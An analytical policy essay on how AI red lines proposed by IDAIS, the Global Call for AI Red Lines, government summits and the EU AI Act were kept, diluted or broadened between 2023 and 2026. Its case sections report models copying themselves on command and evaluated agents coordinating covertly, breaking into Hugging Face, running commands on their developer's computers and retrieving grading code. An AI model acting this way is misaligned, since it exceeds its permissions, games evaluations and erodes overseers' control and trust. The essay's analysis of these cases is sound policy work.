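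"Verifiable" was an improvement on the Beijing statement, but the signatories were now asking the international community to establish red lines, sixteen months after proposing five of their own. They also described the lines as actions that AI must never take, whereas three of the Beijing lines had forbidden abilities. This change makes the lines easier to accept, since many useful systems have dangerous abilities, but harder to verify in advance, particularly if the systems can deceive their testers. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, favours independent checks that do not expose a developer's trade secrets, but adds that expecting verification to remove politics from the technology would be naive. Chinese and American officials could agree on a method of testing and still disagree about where to put the line.

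The London statement never uses the term "red lines". The participants met at the Royal Society to discuss attacks by people using AI, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints their statement in Chinese and English. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that all four founders took part, so new leadership can't explain the omission.

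The signatories warned that people with very little capacity of their own would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, backed by a legal compact and not just voluntary promises. They wrote that these delays need not be permanent. For biology, they proposed screening orders for synthetic DNA, filtering dangerous material out of training data, and graded oversight modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories.

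In Beijing in 2024, the signatories wrote that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In 2026 they instead assumed that such systems would exist and asked who should have access to them, with trusted defenders going first. They had good reason to change their approach, because a system that can find flaws in software can also help repair them. Banning the ability would remove the threat, but it would also deprive hospitals and power companies of that help.

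More strangely, they described something close to a violation of their old line without mentioning the line. They reported that some leading systems could now execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. On biology, they cited controlled studies in which AI gave people "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, compared with internet access alone. The Beijing line had forbidden systems to "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The match is not exact, because writing protocols is not designing a weapon. But if the list had still been guiding their work, they should have asked here whether a model had crossed the line, and Tsinghua AIR's text contains no such question.

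The forum's demand for safety spending also became less specific. The Oxford signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund outside safety research in the same proportion. The Beijing statement repeated the figure. The Venice statement instead called for new verification funds that should grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending, and the London statement asked for sustained funding without giving a number. The comparison is imperfect because the Venice funds had a narrower purpose. Still, the number was gone within six months of the Beijing statement, even though the people who had written it ran the forum. A word search would have revealed the deletion, but that did not prevent it.

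### The models that copied themselves

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, which reported tests on two models that anyone can download, one from Meta and one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers connected each model to software that let it operate a computer, told it to copy itself, and left it alone. Meta's model produced a separate running copy in half of the trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine out of ten.

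Whether this crossed the Beijing line depends on whether the "and" in its wording means that a system needs both approval and assistance. The researchers approved the copying by asking for it, but they did not assist once the trial began. If a system needs both, the two models crossed the line. If approval is enough, the experiment did not show a violation, although it did show an ability that the models could presumably also use without approval.

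The result is also weak evidence of danger, because a model copying itself on a computer where the researchers have prepared everything is very different from a model escaping and surviving. In April 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which split self-replication outside a controlled setting into its parts, such as obtaining computing power and staying in operation once copied. The institute concluded that the leading models of the time posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, though they managed many of the parts and were improving quickly. In December 2025 it reported that two models had passed more than 60 per cent of its self-replication tests. It had not seen any model try to copy itself unprompted, and it thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed.

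In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines for seven dangers, including self-replication, along with lower early-warning lines. The laboratory tested 18 leading models and found that none had crossed a red line, although some had passed the early-warning line for self-replication. Seven months earlier, another research group in Shanghai had tested older models and concluded that AI had already crossed the red line for self-replication. Each group had to decide for itself what counted as crossing that line, because the Beijing text did not specify this.

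Meta and Alibaba left their models available for download. Pan, who had said that AI had breached the list of red lines, signed the Shanghai statement the following summer. Some of the people who had signed the list also signed the statement.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the evaluation was scored.

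The line on cyberattacks fits this case best. The agents acted autonomously in the relevant sense, since OpenAI had set them a test and had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. But the line also requires "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Agents that break in to learn how a test is scored may do their victim little damage, in which case the attack itself would not count. However, the line also forbids being *able* to carry out a seriously harmful attack, and hundreds of agents that can break into a technology company could probably break into places where the damage would be greater. The text could therefore be read either way on whether the agents crossed the line.

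The lines on power and deception are also relevant. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), on July 19 five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Most people would call that an undue increase in power, even if a small one. An agent that knows how its developers will grade it is also better placed to mislead them about what it can do, which is the concern behind the deception line. One incident cannot establish whether an agent would do so "consistently".

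The worst documented case of AI agents breaking out of a test is relevant to three of the five red lines, but it clearly crosses at most one, the vaguest of them. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A court can hear that claim without deciding whether the agents crossed any red line.

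### AI research with a signature on it

The third case involves no incident. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. These agents are helping to create more capable AI systems, which the Beijing drafters expressly included in their first red line. This breaks no rule, because OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks and approve the work.

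If approval alone keeps a developer within the line, this process will never cross it. A company could approve a year of automated research in advance and leave the AI systems to carry it out. If the line also requires human assistance, it does restrict the company, but no single step would turn an assisted project into an unassisted one. Human assistance would shrink a little every month, from writing the code to choosing the experiments to reading the summaries. Some companies have set their own thresholds for AI self-improvement.

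The danger people fear from self-improving AI does not depend much on whether humans approve the improvement. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese computer scientist who had briefed his country's top leadership on AI that spring, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI. Human approval would not slow that development. Because the Beijing line makes an exception for approved self-improvement, it guards against systems that improve themselves without their developers' knowledge, but not against systems whose developers willingly allow it.

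### Nothing happens at the line

In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Oxford signatories recommended red lines that "if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy of it. They wanted governments to cooperate so that they could always carry this out. The Oxford statement named no specific red lines, and the Beijing statement, which named five, did not include the termination requirement.

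The Beijing signatories' enforcement proposals are almost all preventive. Governments would register the most powerful models, national regulators would adopt common requirements, and countries that failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The closest the signatories come to proposing a response to a crossed line is a phrase about giving governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The text does not say who would declare that a model had crossed a line, or whether and how soon they would have to act.

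In Venice, IDAIS came a little closer to saying what should happen when a red line is crossed. It called for incident reporting, contingency plans for severe incidents, and automatic checks that would shut a model down if someone used it outside the conditions assumed in its safety case. But it did not connect any of these measures to a crossing of the Beijing red lines.

Oxford's penalty would be hard to combine with Beijing's list. Few governments would agree to immediately shut down a valuable system and all its copies because it had been found to have "unduly" increased its influence. A harsher penalty requires a more precise red line. The penalty also can't be enforced on some systems. No government could have terminated every copy of the two models in the Fudan experiment, which were on people's computers all over the world.

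The Beijing wording also leaves nobody to hold responsible. The subject of every sentence on the list is an AI system, which cannot pay a fine or appear in court. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, whose lead author signed the first three statements, argue for red lines that constrain both advanced AI and the people and organisations behind it, which would at least identify who must answer for a violation.

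Schelling's point was that abandoning one commitment weakens the others. It applies here because when the Fudan paper claimed that a red line had been crossed, the Beijing text did not require anyone even to check the claim.

### A forum that nobody broadened

The dialogues have always been a small gathering of people worried about extreme risk, and their agenda never broadened to other topics. No labour ministry sent anyone to Venice to ask for text on jobs, and no host had an AI industry to promote. The Beijing red lines therefore never faced the pressure to add other topics that red lines are supposed to withstand. Even if all five had survived word for word until 2026, that would have shown little about how they would fare at a summit of a hundred governments.

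The Beijing red lines did not last, which counts somewhat against the idea that specific wording lasts on its own. In the signatories' defense, a published list need not be reprinted at every meeting, and Venice did refer back to it. The dialogues also deliberately changed subject each time, from enforcement to deception to attacks. But London dealt with two of the five Beijing subjects, cyberattacks and weapons, and even there nobody used the red lines.

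Loss of human control fell furthest in priority. It motivated three of the Beijing red lines and dominated the Shanghai meeting, but the London statement gives it half a sentence near the end, among the "broader set of risks ahead". Mass-casualty attacks, another catastrophic risk, displaced it, rather than milder concerns. The choice is understandable, since the London signatories thought such attacks were a year away or less. Still, it suggests that a more urgent risk can displace a danger even among people who all take that danger seriously.

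A wider group of former heads of state, Nobel laureates and AI experts met the same spring. In March 2026 they issued The Elders' *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026), an appeal to governments to manage AI in the public interest. It named three areas for urgent action: peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment. Biological, chemical and nuclear risks got one sentence under peace and security, close to military AI and followed by surveillance, disinformation and the water consumption of data centres. The Elders also wrote that AI safety must expand to cover social, political and economic effects.

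Three weeks later the London scientists published a statement that contained no red lines but was entirely about attacks that could cause society-wide harm. The choice of participants seems to have kept the focus on catastrophic risk more reliably than the Beijing list of red lines did. Summit hosts can hardly copy this method, because they need the ministries and companies that a private dialogue can leave out.

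## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and its changing list

The dialogues stayed on catastrophic risk largely because their organisers chose who attended. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* instead sought as many prominent signatories as possible, from many fields. Its examples of red lines have become broader since its launch.

### A call without a line in it

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, started the campaign and ran it with The Future Society, which advises governments on AI, and CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the United Nations' 80th anniversary meeting on 22 September 2025. The press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. The individuals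 included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026, more than 300 individuals, 11 of them former heads of state or ministers, and more than 90 organisations had signed.

All four founders of the dialogues signed. So did people from companies that had never appeared on the dialogues' lists, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. They signed as individuals, and neither company is among the signatory organisations. The organisations range from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful systems, to ChildSafeNet and Climate Policy Radar.

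The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists dangers that AI could make worse: engineered pandemics, disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people "including children", threats to national and international security, mass unemployment, and human rights violations. The organisers also warn that humans may find it increasingly hard to keep control of AI systems. They call for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" and ask governments to reach it by the end of 2026, with the lines in operation and robustly enforced.

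None of the four paragraphs forbids anything. The text refers in general terms to "universally unacceptable" risks and includes a deadline, but it does not specify which acts a government that signed it would have to stop.

The red lines appear only as examples, in an FAQ on the campaign's website. The organisers wrote there that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and that scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions together. They also noted that the answers might not reflect every signatory's views. So the signatories agreed that there should be red lines, and the organisers could change the examples without asking the signatories.

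### Eight examples become ten

The Call launched with eight examples of red lines, four for uses of AI and four for its behaviour. By July 2026 it listed ten. The last column of the table shows whether a serious violation of each line could, by itself, kill very many people or take AI out of human control for good.

| Example | What it would forbid | Change by July 2026 | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
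| Nuclear command | Giving AI launch authority or critical command decisions | None | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control | None | Arguable |
| Mass surveillance | AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | None | No |
| Impersonation | AI that lets users believe it is human | None | No |
| Children's safety | AI-made child abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | New | No |
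| Persuasion | AI that out-persuades human experts and manipulates large populations | New | No |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Longer | Arguable |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that facilitates their development | None | Yes |
| Self-replication | AI able to copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation | None | Yes |
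| Termination | AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it | None | Yes |

Children's safety and persuasion really are additions to the list, since neither is among the launch post's examples. But the campaign's signed text had mentioned the manipulation of people, including children, from the beginning, so neither concern was new to the campaign.

Both seem to come from a closed-door session that The Future Society held in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. Its report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, makes the same recommendation, that AI products for children undergo "child-rights impact assessments" before release. It gives the same reason, that the harms build up over time and may not be visible at first.

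The new example on children is only partly a red line. It begins with a ban on generating child sexual abuse material, as clear a prohibition as any on the list. The other measures are impact assessments and continuous monitoring. These are ordinary regulation, since a company could carry out both and still release the product. The experts in London had disagreed about how far restrictions should go. Some wanted strict bans, while others warned that broad ones could violate children's freedom of expression or keep them from learning to live with AI.

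The persuasion example was weaker on the website than in London. Some participants had proposed keeping any system off the market if it could shift people's beliefs on a scale that threatened the autonomy of many users. The July version covers such a system only if it is also "used to manipulate large populations simultaneously". A developer can test for the ability before release but can't find out how customers have used the system until afterwards.

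The cyber example, by contrast, became more specific. The organisers kept the original sentence and added three things that it covers "at minimum": an autonomous end-to-end attack on well-defended critical infrastructure, the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, and large-scale theft of passwords and other credentials by novices who use AI to trick people. Testers now have more specific criteria, but the example covers ordinary fraud as well as attacks that could shut down a power grid.

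The behaviour examples also differ from the Beijing lines. Most of the campaign's examples prohibit the development, deployment or release of a system, so a developer can be held responsible for a violation. But the Beijing exception for self-improvement mentioned both human approval and assistance, while the campaign's version requires only authorisation, which resolves the ambiguity in developers' favour. The campaign's list omits two of the Beijing subjects, power seeking and deception.

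### The count

The table below tallies the results and compares them with the five lines that IDAIS proposed in Beijing. The IDAIS lines on replication, power seeking, weapons and deception pass the test. The cyber line is arguable, because financial losses can be enough to cross it.

| List | Items | Yes | Arguable | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Global Call, September 2025 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
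| Global Call, July 2026 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Each list has four clearly catastrophic items, but their share falls from 80 per cent to 50 and then to 40. If the arguable items are included, the share falls from 100 per cent to 75 and then to 60. Superhuman persuasion is in neither group because the example given for it is about influence campaigns aimed at elections and social stability. It might also help an AI system escape human control, but even if it is counted as arguable, the combined share still falls slightly between the two versions of the campaign's list.

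The Beijing list is not an earlier draft of the campaign's, so comparing the two mostly reflects who wrote each one. Comparing the campaign's own two versions is fairer, but they differ by only two items. Counting items also gives each one the same weight, however important it is to negotiators. The count measures only how much of this list is about catastrophe. Child sexual abuse material is still a grave harm that belongs on someone's agenda.

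Still, the pattern matches only one of the three forms of dilution, because new items outnumbered the catastrophic examples. Nobody dropped a catastrophic example or reworded one into something milder, and all eight original examples were still on the July page.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had exactly the same four paragraphs in February 2026, and again in July, as at launch. Those paragraphs contain no prohibitions, yet they lasted better than the list of examples. The case for red lines predicts the reverse, but more than 200 people had signed the general text, so the organisers could hardly edit it, and nobody had signed the examples. Signatures might have protected specific prohibitions equally well if the organisers had put any in the text.

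The way the organisers chose their examples also made the list likely to grow. They wanted boundaries that "can command broad international consensus", and for several examples they note who already supports them. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, back the ban on mass surveillance, and the United States and China both accept the one on nuclear command. If examples are chosen for agreement rather than severity, there is a very strong case for including the protection of children. A test of severity would have excluded it, along with surveillance and impersonation.

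### Six domains from six workshops

The campaign held six workshops in five countries during its first six months. According to the July version of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
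- children's safety

Two of the six are catastrophic by the test used above, two are arguable and two are not. The six leave out surveillance and impersonation, which were among the original examples, so the workshops did not simply add to the list. An agenda made of these six would be somewhat more focused than one made of the ten examples.

The claim of independence is hard to accept as it stands, because the same organisers ran all the workshops and The Future Society writes that the call directly informed the London session. Participants who had read the campaign's examples were likely to suggest similar ones.

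London's results also don't quite match the six recurring domains. The Future Society reports seven areas from that session, one of which combines children's safety and manipulation. Two others are missing from the six: AI in control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The organisers may have had sensible reasons to merge and omit areas, but then the six domains are a summary they made afterwards, not a list that every session arrived at independently.

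The London report lists 18 red lines that participants discussed across the seven areas. Four concern human rights and justice, including a ban on AI deciding criminal sentences, and one concerns weapons of mass destruction. The single line on weapons could mean the subject got little attention, or that one line was enough because treaties already forbid those weapons. Participants did argue for relying on the existing treaties, since new ones might turn out weaker.

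### "None of these lines seem very red to me"

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA, wrote in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that almost all members of the UN Security Council favoured regulating AI or setting red lines for it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied soon after the campaign's launch that its lines were not red "in the sense of being bright clear lines", and that a call for red lines ought to propose at least one.

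To make the point, he rewrote the call to say that governments should agree to govern AI well by the end of 2026 and make sure that the governance is of high quality. He thought the real text meant little more than this. Everyone wants good rules, but people disagree about what the rules should be.

Segerie pointed Habryka to the examples, so Habryka wrote three more in the same style. They would ban AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population, AI that communicates inaccurate things or serves as propaganda, and AI that takes water from communities short of it. He thought all three were terrible policies, but he could find nothing in the campaign's list that would rule them out, and he said they would have fit in there. He also warned of conflict later, when signatories discovered that they had agreed to very different things.

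Habryka also objected to a line proposed by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. He noted that current systems already help a little with biological weapons, so the line, taken literally, would ban AI development immediately. Segerie answered that this was not the campaign's wording and that some red lines are "pretty useless". But the campaign's own example has the same problem, because it forbids systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction without specifying how much help is too much.

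Segerie's main defence was that a specific line in the text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team could not agree on wording, and he believed some of the versions they considered would have done more harm than good. He saw the call as a first step, to be followed by negotiations over which lines to draw. A technical body could then turn each line into tests and revise them as the science improved. He had run a workshop on concrete lines that same day.

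Segerie also rejected the idea that a red line needs a natural cutoff. Habryka had pointed out that AI models keep getting better at self-replication without passing any obvious one. Segerie replied that nuclear plants and aircraft have no natural cutoff either. Their regulators settled on a tolerable chance of catastrophe, which he put at one in 10,000 a year. He wrote that they could have chosen a limit ten times higher or lower, and that the important thing was to have one.

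This is a good answer to the problem that Schelling's theory raises for gradual dangers. Once an authority has chosen a number, even an arbitrary one, everyone can expect everyone else to use it. But the approach works for nuclear plants because engineers can estimate how often the parts fail and a regulator can refuse a licence. Nobody can yet calculate the yearly chance that a particular AI system escapes control, and no body exists to do the calculating. Such a body would also need governments to tell it what to forbid. It could work out how much help with a pathogen counts as "facilitating" a weapon, but it would have no mandate to decide whether impersonation belongs on the same list as biological weapons.

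Experts on chemical weapons have at least begun this work. The organisers note that in March 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which monitors the treaty banning these weapons, reported on how people might misuse AI to make them. The organisation is close to what Segerie had in mind, since it is a technical body backed by an existing treaty.

Other readers were disappointed that the call did not mention extinction. Segerie said the organisers had hesitated, then left the word out because it "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which early feedback from signatories suggested was more concrete for policymakers.

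Nobody outside the campaign can check how many people would have declined to sign if the text had included the word "extinction". The scientists could probably have accepted it, since Bengio, Hinton and Zhang had all signed a 2023 statement about extinction risk, but a former prime minister has different concerns. Leaving it out did little harm. Extinction is an outcome rather than an act, so mentioning it would not have made any prohibition clearer, and loss of control kept its own paragraph.

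Habryka has the stronger argument about the lines. Segerie could fairly say that the call asks for more than good governance, because it demands an international agreement, real prohibitions, enforcement and a date, but those demands don't specify what an inspector should look for. Segerie seems to agree, since he wrote in another comment that red lines to date had been "largely vague" and were not yet implementable.

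The call is the reverse of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, because its signatories agreed on the principle of having red lines but left the concrete results open. Stix and Maas had warned against such agreements. The campaign received about 300 media mentions by Segerie's count, and he argued that this publicity made it worthwhile even if the policy never came about. The campaign succeeded in getting red lines onto the agenda, but the 2026 additions to the list suggest that Habryka was right to worry about what else could be added.

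He was less convincing about autonomous weapons, which he thought had very little to do with catastrophic risk. In the wrong hands, a large number of weapons that pick their own targets could kill a great many people, even though a single one picking one target is not a catastrophe. He also feared that a ban might make governments feel they had dealt with AI and could relax about everything else. That is possible, but he gave no evidence for it.

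### Self-improvement moves to the front

On 24 September 2026, a year after the launch, CeSIA and The Future Society published the *Statement on RSI 2026* with AI Safety Connect, a group that brings diplomats and AI researchers together. The statement opens with the danger that AI could escape human control. Its first demand is to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely".

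The first of three further demands is for clear liability rules and an independent authority that can make developers demonstrate the safety of their most capable systems, including those they use only internally. The second is for outside auditors to decide what to test and to publish what they find. The third is for companies to report serious incidents promptly and for governments to prepare an international response that includes ways of shutting systems down.

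The new demand is in one respect much stronger than the example on the campaign's website, which allows self-improvement if a human authorises it. The new demand has no such exception.

The phrase "until it can be done safely" contains no numerical threshold. The Global Call for AI Red Lines observes that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and proposes that governments use those limits to establish a common threshold that an independent party can verify. The London participants had already found it difficult to choose a limit. AI systems were by then helping to train other AI systems, so any limit would look arbitrary and every side would contest it. The phrase avoids this problem by leaving open who decides what is safe.

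The Global Call for AI Red Lines still covers the concerns of its wider coalition. It mentions the manipulation of children, human rights violations and "other systemic risks", and presents the limit as a way to deal with all of these. It argues that institutions need time to respond to any harm from AI, and that AI that improves itself would leave them less time. Someone who cares mainly about children could accept that argument without sharing the fear of losing control. This is a more promising way to treat a broad agenda than adding an item for each member, because everybody's concern becomes a reason for the same prohibition.

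So the focus narrowed, but to only half of catastrophic risk. The 2025 call listed engineered pandemics first among its dangers, but the new statement does not mention pandemics or biological weapons. The only phrase that could cover them is "threats to national and international security". The dialogues' London statement, issued five months earlier, had almost exactly the opposite emphasis.

Far fewer people signed the new statement than the 2025 call. Four days after publication, it had the support of 22 organisations and nine individuals, none of whom was a former head of state or a Nobel laureate. The gap doesn't show that the sharper demand drove people away, because the organisers spent months collecting names for the 2025 call. Some of Segerie's colleagues had thought they could finish that project within ten days of the Paris summit in February, but it took until September. CHAI,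 the third organiser of the 2025 call, is also not an author of the new statement, although its executive director, Mark Nitzberg, signed it.

### The end of 2026

As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the call's deadline, governments have not reached the agreement it asked for. They were unlikely to do so even if the organisers' plan had succeeded. Under the plan published at the launch, states would endorse some initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva would define them more precisely in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing ministers would launch them. The best outcome in the plan was therefore the start of treaty talks, whereas the text that people signed asked for an agreement already in operation, with robust enforcement.

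Ten weeks after the launch, the organisers' own experts at the London session broadly agreed that small steps through existing coalitions and laws were more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty, and suggested, for example, writing red lines into government purchasing rules. Funding was also uncertain. CeSIA sought at least $150,000 for a year of diplomacy in *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, but the appeal's page showed no pledges nine days before it closed in January 2026. The workshops went ahead, so CeSIA and its partners must have had other funds.

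Like a specific prohibition, a deadline lets anyone see when governments have failed to meet it. The organisers gave up this advantage in September 2026. Their new statement mentions the old deadline as something the call had "asked" for, and urges governments to open negotiations "now".

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. That year would end almost eleven months after the call's deadline, and a framework for managing risks is not a list of prohibitions. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated an older,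 more specific request for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty covering lethal autonomous weapons, the example that Habryka had thought least relevant to catastrophe.

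## What governments kept, dropped and added

Governments first put catastrophic risk into a joint text at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. Six months later, ministers in Seoul promised to propose thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris. Following Bletchley's general warning and Seoul's specific, dated promise through the later summits gives a rough test of which kind of wording lasts.

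The test is rough because a threshold is not a prohibition. The joint texts of the four summits contain no prohibitions, so they provide no evidence of how a real red line would fare at a summit.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The Bletchley signatories were not thinking only of catastrophe. A UK government press release lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as their particular concerns.

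In Seoul in May 2024, the ministers wrote of "severe" risks instead of "catastrophic" ones, but they specified two dangers, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. AI might give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* adds that the ministers meant systems acting "without explicit human approval or permission". The scientists in Beijing had used almost the same words two months earlier. The ministers' drafters may have drawn on their wording, but the phrase is ordinary enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

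The wording on catastrophic risk became more precise in Seoul even as the agenda grew. In the same statement, the ministers also asked for low-power chips, better digital literacy, and easier access to AI resources for small firms. Adding topics doesn't have to weaken the language on catastrophic risk, at least in a document long enough to cover them all.

The ministers had agreed to identify where risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", so a developer past that point could still go ahead with the right safeguards. Computer Weekly's headline overstated this by using the term "red lines". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described the companies' separate Seoul commitments more strictly, as thresholds beyond which they would not release a model. She said countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe", but she attached no consequence to crossing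 them.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI whose priorities were access, openness, ethics, jobs and the environment. The drafters praised Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep working on AI's risks to information integrity. They did not mention catastrophic harm or explain why they proposed no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for roughly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, while the British government complained that the statement did too little on national security.

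The declaration from India's summit in February 2026 drew more signatures, from over 80 countries, including the United States and China. It covered seven themes, such as economic growth, skills and access to computing. One of the seven was security and trust, which it presented mainly as a foundation for wider use of AI, with voluntary measures led by industry. Leading developers also made new promises in Delhi, but these concerned data on how people use AI and testing in more languages.

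| Summit | Catastrophic harm | Severe-risk thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Introduced | Not yet proposed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Kept as "severe risks", with examples | Promised for Paris |
| Paris, February 2025 | Dropped, with safety redefined around trust and information | Dropped |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Still absent, with security outnumbered six to one | Still absent |

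The specific promise lasted no longer than the general phrase, since both disappeared at the same summit. France and India, which hosted the two summits after the promise was made, had both signed it. But President Emmanuel Macron's drafters were writing a new text, so nobody had to delete the promise from the old one.

### A promise without an owner

Governments did keep another promise with the same deadline. In Seoul they backed a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with the next edition due before the Paris summit. It came out in January 2025, and a second edition followed a year later. Bengio chaired the report, British officials ran its secretariat, and governments nominated experts to advise on it, whereas nobody was in charge of the thresholds, which had 28 signatories.

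The politicians behind the thresholds also lost power quickly. Donelan's party lost the British election in July 2024, South Korea's parliament impeached its president that December, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden three weeks before the Paris summit. These changes probably hurt the plan but don't fully explain its disappearance, because the scientific report depended on the British government more than the thresholds did and still came out on time. The report had staff and a budget, which seem to have mattered more than how precisely ministers worded either promise.

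A network of government AI safety institutes also grew out of Seoul. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes still compare ways of testing dangerous models, and a good part of the staff working on catastrophic risk remains, so searching for the word "safety" would overstate the dilution.

### Europe's list of bans

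The European Union has the closest thing to a binding list of red lines. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally banned eight practices:

- manipulating people covertly or deceptively in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly for it
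- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of them
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce such things as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public by live face recognition and similar methods for law enforcement, with exceptions

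A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The eight bans protect individuals from surveillance, manipulation and unfair treatment, and none concerns catastrophic risk. The ban on manipulation comes closest, since an AI system could in theory escape human control by manipulating people, but the lawmakers almost certainly didn't have that in mind. Not every ban is absolute. With authorisation, police may use live face recognition to look for a kidnapping victim or prevent a terrorist attack, so the lawmakers did weigh benefits against harms in that case. The Act also exempts military and national security uses.

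Another part of the Act covers catastrophic risk. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Under a code of practice, these include loss of control and help with biological weapons. The requirement uses general risk language, but a regulator enforces it.

In 2026 the EU loosened the Act under pressure from industry. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU delayed the obligations for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months. Lawmakers did not relax the bans, and they added one on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

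This is the best evidence from any government that specific prohibitions survive when priorities shift towards growth, but it has two weaknesses. The postponed high-risk obligations relied on technical standards that were not ready, whereas the bans had already applied to companies for more than a year. Lawmakers also did not postpone the duty to manage systemic risks, so a general requirement backed by a regulator survived too.

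The addition matters more for whether other concerns dilute attention to catastrophic risk. The first new item on Europe's list was a response to public anger about apps that undress people in photographs. The European Commission has to consider every year whether the list needs changing, so a ban on self-replicating systems, for example, could still be added. A fixed list can protect the concerns already on it for a long time, but Europe's list does not include catastrophic risk.

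### One sentence about nuclear weapons

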